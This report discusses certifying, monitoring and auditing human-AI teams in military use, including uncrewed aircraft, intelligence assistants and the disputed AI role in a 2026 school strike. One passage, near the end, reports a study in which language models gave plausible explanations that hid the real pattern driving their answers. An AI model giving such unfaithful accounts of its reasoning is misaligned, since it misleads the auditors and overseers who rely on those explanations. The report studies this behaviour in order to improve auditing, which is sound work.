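The formula assumes independent trials, but a pilot who misreads the aircraft's display on Monday may well misread it again on Tuesday. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* defines as:

DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of missions per team, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same team. It is 0 if the missions are independent and 1 if every mission by a team has the same result. Dividing the total number of missions by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. For 30 teams that fly ten missions each, with a correlation of 0.3:

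300 / (1 + 0.3 × 9) = 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81

If there are no failures, 81 independent trials rule out a failure rate above about 3.6%, while 300 would rule out 1%.

Flying more missions with the same teams helps very little. At this correlation, 30 teams are equivalent to at most 100 independent trials (30/0.3), however often they fly. To match 299 independent trials, testers would need 111 teams flying ten missions each, or 195 teams flying two each.

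The correlation is hard to know. Most values in education research lie between 0 and 0.2, but those for pilots and aircraft may be different. If a test produces no failures, testers would have to estimate the correlation from earlier trials or the teams' mission scores. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating the number of independent units as the main sample size. With 30 teams and no failures, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than one team in ten would have any failure in ten missions.

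### Combining simulation, live trials and field data

Few air forces could find 299 pilots to certify one software version, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation. Certifiers need to decide what each kind of evidence can support and when to collect it.

Blasch and colleagues divide certification into four stages, and a system that does badly at any of them has to stop or try again:

1. At the idea stage, reviewers ask whether the job needs AI at all. A traffic light has only three states, so reading one may not.
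2. At the design stage, developers choose a method and try it on data.
3. At the test stage, testers check that the system works as its developers intended.
4. At the deployment stage, they check it in all the expected conditions, including how people work with it. If it passes, the developer publishes a manual with warnings about what it cannot do.

Stroeve and colleagues use a more detailed scale of nine "human readiness levels" for the later stages. People try a prototype in a simulation of part of the job at level 5 and in a realistic simulator or the actual environment at level 6. Representative users work with it in its operational environment at level 7. Approval mainly belongs at level 8, and level 9 covers monitored use in service.

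The following table sets out what each kind of evidence could contribute for the uncrewed aircraft.

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation without people | Thousands of runs, which can reveal rare combinations of faults | Simulated pilots may not make real pilots' mistakes |
| Simulator with pilots | Tests of all four properties, including dangerous situations | Pilots know that they cannot crash |
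| Live trials | A check on whether the simulator's results hold in the air | Too few flights to measure rare failures |
| Field data | Failure rates with ordinary pilots over months or years | Commanders choose the missions, and some failures go unnoticed |

An assessor should use the live trials to check the simulator, not simply add them to the simulated ones. Suppose the aircraft completes 320 simulator missions and 24 live sorties without a safety failure. The live sorties alone could not rule out a failure rate of 11%, but they can test the simulator's accuracy. The testers should therefore use the simulator to predict the live scores before anyone flies. If they predict a mission score of about 85 and the live average is 71, they need to find out what the simulator gets wrong before they rely on its other results.

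Failure rates depend on the conditions, so Levy and Perl estimate the overall rate by multiplying the rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then adding the results. In this invented example, the failure rates stay the same but the enemy jams the aircraft's signals more often in war.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of missions in peacetime | Share of missions in war |
|---|---|---|---|
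| Clear air | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| Cloud | 2% | 25% | 20% |
| Jamming | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.7% | 4.8% |

An authority that accepted failure rates up to 2% could certify the aircraft on the peacetime average and then see it fail in nearly 5% of wartime missions. It is safer to apply the limit to each condition separately and exclude jamming from the certificate until the aircraft can handle it.

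### A sample certificate

**This certificate is an illustration. The aircraft is fictional and all the details are invented.**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | One fighter pilot directing one or two Example-1 uncrewed aircraft |
| Version | Autonomy software 4.2.1 and cockpit display 2.0. The aircraft may adapt to the pilot during a mission, but its memory clears after landing |
| Tasks | Reconnaissance, and escort of transport aircraft |
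| User training | Qualified fighter pilots with 12 hours of simulator training on this version, who have passed a pairing check in the past six months |
| Conditions | Day or night, over land or sea, with a data-link delay of up to two seconds |
| Exclusions | Releasing weapons, jamming of satellite navigation, and flight over cities |
| Safety failure | Entering forbidden airspace, or coming closer to another aircraft than the agreed minimum distance |
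| Evidence | No safety failures in 320 simulator missions by 40 pilots, or in 24 live sorties by 12 of them |
| Result | A safety-failure rate below 2% per mission in the simulator, with 95% confidence |
| Outside these conditions | The aircraft alerts the pilot, leaves the task and flies to an agreed holding area |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or immediately if the software or display changes |

The 320 simulator missions count as about 188 independent trials if the correlation between missions by the same pilot is 0.1. That is enough for the 2% limit, which requires 149 trials without a failure, but not for a 1% limit.

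A certificate this specific will not last long. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes a similar tension in cybersecurity, where the more detailed a certification is, "the more time-restricted it may be". A vaguer certificate would last longer but would be less useful to a commander who needs to know whether the aircraft can fly tonight's mission. The 12-month limit also makes the authority review the certificate even if the software has not changed, because enemy tactics and pilots' habits may have changed.

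### Certify the vehicle, license the driver, approve the pairing

Blasch and colleagues compare AI certification to a driving licence. The authorities first certify the car, and the driver then takes a test in a certified car. For an AI teammate, the equivalent would be to certify the aircraft with its software and then license the pilot to direct it. But they point out that certifying the person and the machine separately "does not necessarily certify the 'system'", so a third step is to approve the pairing.

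The third step is less important for cars because their controls are much alike and they do not adapt to the driver. An AI teammate may adapt to the pilot, and its next version may give warnings in a different way. Aircraft are a closer comparison, because pilots already need separate qualifications for some types.

A scheme could avoid testing every pairing in full by certifying the aircraft with a broad sample of pilots and giving each new pilot a short pairing check, such as three simulator missions with a few planted errors. This check would catch only serious problems, since a pairing that failed in 30% of missions would still pass all three about a third of the time. The main evidence would have to come from the trial with the broad sample of pilots and from monitoring each pairing in service.

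### Monitoring and suspension

Monitoring after certification has to check whether the aircraft is still within its certified conditions and whether it still performs as well as it did in the tests. Onboard software can help with the first check. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects when conditions go beyond the certified range and triggers a fallback, such as the holding area in the sample certificate. The monitor also needs testing, because it won't trigger the fallback if it fails to recognise jamming.

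The authority can compare failures in service with the certified limit. An aircraft with a true failure rate of 2% would have six or more safety failures in 100 missions only about 1.5% of the time, so six failures in a block of 100 would be a reasonable trigger for suspending the certificate. A collision or an unexplained near miss should lead to immediate suspension, whatever the failure count.

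Suspension need not ground every aircraft. If all six failures happened in cloud, the authority could limit the certificate to clear air while the developer investigates. The developer should have to pass new trials in cloud before the authority lifts the restriction. A few weeks without a failure would show very little if the aircraft had hardly flown in cloud.

### Which changes need a new test?

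Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever a developer makes a material update or the operating conditions change. For a team, the authority also has to consider changes to the display and the people. A possible set of rules is:

| Change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | All the software tests, including backward compatibility, then missions with pilots |
| New display or wording of warnings | The communication tests with pilots |
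| Users with different training or from another country | Generalisation, adaptation and communication tests with a sample of the new users |
| More aircraft per pilot | Full team trials at the new size |
| New task, region or type of enemy | Trials in the new conditions |
| Correction to the manual that does not affect how pilots use the aircraft | None, but the developer informs the authority |

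Good test results for a pilot working with two aircraft are weak evidence about a pilot working with four, because the need for coordination can grow faster than the number of aircraft. A pilot and two aircraft form three pairs that may have to coordinate, while a pilot and four aircraft form ten. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army journal article, also warns that communication becomes harder to manage as teams grow, and that people's decisions may lag further behind the machines'.

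These rules work only if the supplier cannot change the software without the authority's knowledge. An air force can install one approved version and block all others. An intelligence agency whose assistant runs on the supplier's servers has less control, because the supplier could replace the language model without notice. The agency could run the model on its own computers, or buy access to a fixed version with advance notice of any change and time to test it.

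Control over updates has also become a legal issue. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

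Full control by the customer also has a drawback, because a frozen version keeps its security flaws until someone tests and installs the repair. A scheme could include a faster route for urgent updates. The developer would run the computer tests overnight, and the authority would issue a temporary certificate for a narrower job, perhaps seven days of reconnaissance only, with one aircraft per pilot. The same route would help after the system is urgently retrained to recognise new camouflage, because pilots would fly with the unfamiliar version only on missions where its mistakes are likely to do less harm.

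## Auditing records and responsibility for decisions

A certificate records how well a team performed in its tests. When a team makes a bad decision in service, investigators have to find out what happened and whether anyone involved could have prevented it. Good records can show what happened but only partly show who should be held responsible.

### Working backwards from one decision

An audit can start from a single decision and follow it back through the people and software that produced it. In an invented example, an intelligence agency tells a minister that an attack this month is unlikely, and the attack comes nine days later. The auditor starts with the published judgment and finds the manager who released it and the analyst who accepted the draft. The auditor then examines the screen the analyst saw, the AI assistant's output and the reports it was based on, and finds the officials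 who approved that version of the assistant.

| Record | What the agency would keep for this judgment |
|---|---|
| Software version | The version numbers of the language model, its standing instructions, the search tool and the editing screen |
| Inputs | The analyst's request, the 14 reports that the search returned, and anything the assistant had stored about the analyst |
| Output and stated confidence | The full 400-word draft: "unlikely", with low confidence because only two reports support it |
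| What the screen showed | The judgment at the top, with the confidence rating behind a link |
| What the person did, and how fast | Accepted the draft after 31 seconds, changed one word and opened no links |
| Order in force | A request for an assessment by 15:00, and a rule that analysts check the sources of every key judgment |
| Who held authority | The analyst for the draft, the duty manager for its release, and a senior official for using the assistant on such assessments |

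The draft takes 100 seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, so the analyst cannot have read it properly in 31 seconds. The record of the screen shows that the analyst never saw the assistant's warning about its low confidence. If the agency had logged only the software, an auditor would conclude that the assistant had warned the analyst.

The agency has to store the draft itself, because a language model may write a different one if an auditor reruns it. An uncrewed aircraft's clock also has to match the fighter's. If it runs three seconds behind, a pilot who cancelled an attack just in time may appear to have cancelled it too late.

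Records of an incident are more reliable than people's memories of it. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's recorded data showed that the airliner was climbing, although several of the crew had reported that it was descending. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, considers automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions, a primary cause of the shootdown. She writes that the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and that the crew trusted the label despite contradictory data.

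### Protecting the records

People whose careers depend on a record should not be able to change it. One common protection is a hash chain. For each new entry, software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the entry and the previous hash. If somebody later changes a recorded time from 31 seconds to 310, the entry no longer matches its hash, and recalculating the hash breaks the link to the next entry.

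Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the agency should send the latest one to an outside inspector every hour or so. This works for secret records too, because the fingerprint does not reveal what the entries contain. Fingerprints cannot show that an event was never logged or that an entry was false from the start, so auditors also need to compare the log with a separate list of decisions.

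The main international standard in this area is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It contains requirements for logging events in AI systems and a common model for the information. ISO and IEC designed it for use with a risk management system. It was still a final draft in mid-2026, but DIN's project page for the German version already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, so it has probably been published or soon will be. The European version is due in June 2027.

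A second European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, also covers logging and went out for comment on 28 May 2026. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Both European documents support the EU's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems. A defence authority could still require 24970 for the software's part of the record, but it would probably have to write its own rules for the parts that cover the screen, the person and the chain of authority.

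### The reconstruction test

An organisation can have a good logging policy and still be unable to find the records of a particular decision. Auditors can check this by picking past decisions at random and giving the organisation a fixed time to reconstruct each one. No published standard appears to require such a test, so the details here are an illustration:

1. Auditors draw the sample from a list that does not depend on the assistant's log, such as the register of published assessments. They add some drafts that analysts rejected, because a wrong rejection can do as much harm as a wrong acceptance.
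2. The agency has two working days to produce all seven records for each decision.
3. An auditor who does not know the case uses them to write an account of what happened.
4. The decision counts as fully reconstructed only if no record is missing and none contradicts another.

Suppose the auditors choose 60 key judgments from one quarter, and the agency fully reconstructs 51 of them, or 85%. With a sample of this size, the share for the whole quarter could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 92%. The other nine each lack one record:

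| Missing record | Decisions | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | 4 | Store an image of the screen when the analyst accepts or rejects a draft |
| Version of the language model | 3 | Require the supplier to give notice of every update |
| A source report that the agency had deleted | 1 | Keep reports for as long as the assessments that used them |
| Who approved the release | 1 | Block publication until a named manager signs |

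The agency produced 411 of the 420 individual records (98%), but only 85% of decisions had a complete set of seven. An auditor should report the lower figure because one missing record can hide the cause of a failure. If each record had an independent 95% chance of surviving, only about 70% of decisions would have a complete set (0.95⁷).

The time limit matters because an authority may have to decide within days whether to suspend a certificate. With three months and enough interviews, most organisations could put together a plausible story. A demanding scheme might require 95% confidence that the organisation can reconstruct more than 95% of its decisions, which would take 59 successful reconstructions in a row.

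### Who could have acted differently?

Traceability doesn't guarantee accountability. Decision accountability means assigning each decision to a person who had the authority, information and time to answer for it. The decision in the example is fully traceable because the records identify the analyst who accepted the draft. But if the agency expected each analyst to process 30 drafts an hour, the analyst had two minutes per draft, with 20 seconds left after reading to check the sources. It would then be unfair to hold only the analyst accountable.

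*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

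A tester could check part of the tracking condition by changing a morally relevant fact. For example, an aircraft could fly 100 simulated attacks under an order to spare civilians, with a bus full of people near the target in half of them. If it breaks off 48 of the 50 attacks with the bus and three of the 50 without it, it is responding to the right fact. Checking the tracing condition depends more on documents and interviews, and the person identified could be someone other than the operator. If the aircraft did not respond to the bus and nobody understood why, neither condition would be met, even if a pilot had approved every attack.

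In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In her comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut. An auditor who looked only at the operators' actions would see an obvious mistake and might never ask who designed the light.

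Elish argues from case histories, so her work does not show how often this happens, and sometimes the operator is at fault. To help judge whether the operator is at fault, safety investigators use a "substitution test", which asks whether other qualified people would have done the same in that position. An agency could give 20 other analysts the same draft, screen and deadline. If 16 accept the draft, the agency should look first at the screen and the workload, but if only two do, it has more reason to question the original analyst's decision.

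### Building control in before it is needed

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes the results of a NATO research group's four years of work on how to build human control into military AI systems. Both work at the UK's defence laboratory, but the paper is research, not British policy. It uses six dimensions of control from earlier NATO work, each a matter of degree. The right-hand column of this table turns them into audit questions.

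| Dimension of control | Audit question |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Could this person refuse, and what happened to others who did? |
| Ability to affect the system | Did the stop command work under the conditions at the time? |
| Time | Was there enough time to notice, understand, decide and act? |
| Understanding of the situation | Did the person have accurate and recent information about what was there? |
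| Understanding of the system | Did they know what the output was based on and how reliable it was? |
| Ability to predict | Could they have foreseen what the system would do next? |

The question about time often has a numerical answer. For example, the pilot has 15 seconds to stop an attack on a decoy. Suppose simulator trials show that a typical pilot needs four seconds to notice the warning, six to understand it, three to decide and one to press the button. The order then takes two seconds to reach the aircraft. The total is 16 seconds, so a typical pilot would be too late to stop the attack even without making a mistake.

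An auditor can then ask who left the pilot too little time. The research group's life cycle runs from law, policy and organisational culture through design, testing, mission planning and training to the mission and a debrief. The designers may have set the warning to appear too late, or the testers may have accepted it after trials with no delay in the link. The mission planners may have given the pilot more aircraft than anyone could watch.

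The group also drafted sample requirements for designers. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project team has to fill in. An auditor can check whether the team replaced the words with a number of seconds, and who chose that number.

People sometimes cannot control a system during a mission, for example when an enemy jams the link. For such cases, Boardman and McNeish describe "prior control", in which people set limits in advance on where, when and how the system may act. The audit must then focus on whoever set those limits, because the pilot may have been unable to intervene.

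### AI-assisted targeting in Operation Epic Fury

The largest public dispute over these questions concerns Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the US company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it also suggests which unit should strike a target and how. According to the White House, the campaign hit more than 13,000 targets in its first 38 days.

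Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did within Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could describe the same work, since a point of interest may later become a target. The Pentagon says that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

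On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Klare puts the deaths at more than 170, most of them children. A preliminary US inquiry found the United States at fault, according to a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery or data from another agency. The maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school.

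President Trump disputes American responsibility. In late June he said that he had not read the Pentagon's report and that "I don't think it was us", according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed war crimes in this strike and one other, though their finding is not a court verdict.

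Nobody has publicly established that AI caused the strike on the school. US investigators examined the possibility, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike was a human error. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he calls AI's role unclear. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said that planners had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot target in the area, but not whether the military had confused it with the school.

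Critics also disagree about how much it matters whether AI made the mistake. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, questions separating human error from AI, because these systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but argues that it can amplify such failures. Crootof blames the Pentagon's targeting process. She points out that the Pentagon had closed a programme to reduce civilian harm, for which it had hired about 166 people.

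All three arguments are plausible, but they concern how such systems can affect decisions. An audit of this strike would need evidence about this target:

| Audit question | What is public | Record that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewers have recent information? | Apparently not, according to the preliminary findings | The target file, with the date of each image and check |
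| Did AI propose or rank this target? | Accounts differ | Maven's version, inputs and output for this target |
| Did the reviewers have enough time? | Unknown | The times at which each reviewer opened and approved the file |
| Could they refuse? | Unknown | The orders in force, and refusals of other targets |
| Who approved the strike? | No official account names anyone | The signed chain of approval |

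The pace of the campaign does not establish how long reviewers spent on each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each. Planners may also have approved some targets before the war. By contrast, a record showing that a reviewer had the school's file open for 40 seconds would be strong evidence of a rushed check.

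According to The Yeshiva World, the military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. These changes may prevent similar mistakes, but auditors need the version from February because the current one might raise a warning that the reviewers never saw.

According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Pentagon's inquiry is a 15-6, an administrative investigation that usually relies on sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action. If it blames one officer for failing to update a file, Elish's argument would apply. Investigators would still need to ask why such old data got through the targeting process, and whether anyone had tested how often reviewers notice outdated data.

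### What the records cannot prove

Some AI systems can write explanations of their own output, but these may not be accurate records of how the system reached it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Newer models may do better, but an auditor can't assume so.

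An explanation is still useful as a claim to test. Suppose the assistant wrote that it judged an attack unlikely because of one informant's report. The auditor could run the same version 20 times with the report and 20 times without it. If the assistant judges an attack unlikely in 18 runs with the report and 17 without it, the report probably made little difference. Other reports may support the same conclusion, though, so the auditor should also remove those before deciding that the explanation was wrong.

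Secrecy limits who can do any of this, and an investigator's independence is worth less if the organisation under investigation controls the report. The head of Central Command ordered the 15-6 investigation into a strike by his own command, although an officer from outside the command conducted it. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that this officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held on to it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

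An inspector can audit secret work without publishing the secrets. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner already inspects the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers and publishes an annual report. A similar inspector could run the reconstruction test and publish the share of decisions that could be reconstructed and the types of record that were missing. It is unclear who would do this in the United States. Kane and Chaudhry note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes assurance one of its four pillars but names no office to carry it out.

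Even a complete log doesn't show that a person exercised judgment. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An analyst who approves the draft after 31 seconds probably hasn't read it, but one who takes ten minutes may not have read it either. Analysts who know that the agency counts opened sources may open them all without reading them.

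Auditors can learn more by combining the logs with planted errors. If an analyst opens every source and still accepts eight of ten planted unsupported judgments, the analyst's checks are probably a formality. The agency should find out whether the analyst's colleagues do the same before it blames the analyst.

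## Should the certificate cover the team or the model alone?

In practice, model-level certification means testing the model with its immediate software but without users. This is cheaper than testing a team, and many buyers can share the results. The argument for testing teams is that users change how well the system performs, and the AI system's own score is a poor predictor of how much.

### When people make the result worse

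*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It puts the different measures on a common scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation (the spread of the results). On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI system.

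The outcome depended strongly on who was better at the task. Two of the tasks they discuss used the same experimental design, the same interface and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both AI systems scored 73% alone, but one team scored 69% and the other 90%, so an assessor who knew only the AI systems' scores could not have predicted the teams' results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. Across all the experiments, teams scored an average of 0.46 standard deviations above people alone when people were the stronger partner, and 0.54 below the AI system alone when the AI system was stronger.

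Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In 420 papers, human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI system alone, combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, human or AI. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is persuasive. However, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Peer review also takes time, so many of the studies probably used older models than those now available.

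Much of this applies to military work. About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose between set options, and people nearly always made the final decision, as a pilot does before an aircraft releases a weapon. But the participants included students and online workers, and few defence users resemble them. Results also varied widely between experiments. The averages therefore can't predict how a military team will perform, though they are a good reason to measure it.

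The same evidence could support removing the person. Battle planning may be a task where AI is stronger. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports an experiment in which the best AI system produced plans that were 97% viable, against 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes. But in other recent Air Force tests, planning algorithms made subtle errors (Breaking Defense, 2026). Where law or policy reserves a decision for a person, the AI system cannot be used alone, so the authority needs to know how good the plans are after battle managers have chosen among them and edited them.

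An accurate AI system may not improve the performance of the people using it. A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI system outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. Some doctors did better with AI help and others did worse, but the average did not show this.

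### A model's score and its usefulness

Tests of software alone can also exaggerate the difference between two products. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5% right, the model GPT-4o got 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16. The models' own scores differed by 32 points, but the estimated improvements differed by only eight, and the uncertainty was too large to say which model helped more.

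*ChatBench* (2025), which introduced the data, also compared the models' accuracy on each question with how much people improved on it. The correlation was only about 0.26. People sometimes left out information that the model needed, and sometimes noticed mistakes in its reasoning. Both models are now old, and two are too few to show how well software scores rank products in general. A current model that rarely errs on a task would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

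### A partner that players dislike

A team can also score well when its human member would prefer a different partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people each play three games with each of two programs. One had learned by a method that discourages private conventions, and the other followed hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people strongly preferred the rule-based program, which they found easier to understand and trusted more.

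Some players preferred the rule-based program even though they had done much better with the learned one. One player scored 70 points out of 75 with the learned program and 35 with the rule-based one, and still gave the rule-based one the strongest possible preference. Experienced players were the most negative about the learned program. After it ignored several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is".

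Hanabi allows almost no free communication and losing has no serious consequences, so the result applies only loosely to military work. Still, experienced pilots would probably be the first to use a new aircraft, and a pilot who finds it baffling may switch off its autonomy. A certifier should therefore record how often pilots switch off the autonomy or ignore it after several weeks' use, but should not reject a safe and effective aircraft because pilots dislike it.

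Newer learned programs are more popular. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played with two of eight programs. Some programs trained by off-belief learning were among the best rated. The dislike in 2021 was therefore not a permanent feature of learned systems.

The follow-up also partly supports testing software alone. Programs that more often discarded a card they had enough information to identify as playable got much lower ratings, and a tester can count such blunders without recruiting anyone. But no measure of the programs' behaviour predicted the ratings strongly. When a program that played at random was excluded, the correlation with ratings was 0.20 for the score with people and 0.05 for the average score with a pool of other programs.

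### Models that succeed alone and fail in pairs

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models a small maze to solve. In one condition, a model worked alone with two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden. In another, two copies of the same model got one map each and had to agree on every move by exchanging messages. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, including many that solved the maze easily alone.

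Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one exchange, the first copy gave the row before the column and the second did the reverse, so the same two numbers meant different squares. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 began and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 is a complete route. When o3 began, its first message usually set out a clear coordinate system.

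The experiment involved no people, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Later models have written programs that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, so the gap may have narrowed. The finding is most relevant to a pilot who directs two uncrewed aircraft from different makers. Before any pilot took part, testers could run the two makers' software together in a simulator and cheaply check whether both use the same map references.

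Testing pairs of AI systems is still a poor substitute for testing teams that include people. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) studied teams in which one partner described a layout and the other tried to reproduce it. Teams with a human instructor had lower final scores than all-AI teams, mostly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. The researchers also found it hard to make language models give instructions as people do, which limits the use of simulated users.

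People can also be the stronger part of a team. *SlackBench* (2026) tests work on collaborative software projects. Three researchers, who could use AI tools such as Claude Code, averaged 84.5%, clearly better than most of the leading AI agents. Three people are too few to settle much, but the result helps balance the meta-analyses.

### If the user answers for the result

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a session at a summit on military AI in Seoul, makes a different argument for testing teams. It argues that armed forces hold people accountable for what AI systems do and often rely on them to correct the machine's mistakes, so a test should show whether people can correct those mistakes. Testers generally do not check this effectively, and they often ignore the possibility that a person will overrule the machine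 when it is right.

The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a system with 95% reliability does worse in practice than one with 90%, because users struggle to make up for its failures. The numbers could work like this:

| Out of 100 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the user acts | 95 | 90 |
| Mistakes that the user corrects | 1 | 7 |
| Right answers that the user wrongly overrules | 2 | 1 |
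| Right in the end | 94 | 96 |

A certificate for the software alone would favour System A. Hepworth adds that traditional military assurance often prescribes inputs and procedures, which may not suit AI because its behaviour is hard to predict. He wants assurance to focus on outcomes. The paper relies on reasoning and professional experience and has no trial data of its own. It also acknowledges a serious practical problem: most systems will get tens of test participants at best, and no validated simulation can yet replace them.

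The USS *Vincennes* case shows why testers need to check both whether users reject correct outputs and whether they trust wrong ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew overruled the ship's combat system, which had rightly classed the plane as civilian. In Crootof's account, the system mislabelled the aircraft and the crew trusted the label. A test of the combat system alone might have caught a wrong label, but under either account it would not have shown how a crew under stress would respond.

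### The case for certifying the model

Software tests are repeatable. In an earlier Air Force experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle-management problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A developer could make that change and rerun every problem the same afternoon. Repeating the test with the whole team would be harder, because the battle managers would remember the problems.

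Repeatability also makes small differences easier to detect. Distinguishing a system that is right 92% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time takes roughly 3,200 cases for each system. A computer can run them overnight, but 40 analysts in a trial would struggle to complete them.

Certifying the model alone also makes responsibility clearer. A supplier can promise in a contract that its software will meet a stated error rate, but it can't control whether an air force halves its training course or sends up pilots who have slept for three hours. If the supplier could lose its certificate because of those choices, it might reasonably refuse to take part. When the certificate covers only the software, a failed test means the supplier has something to repair.

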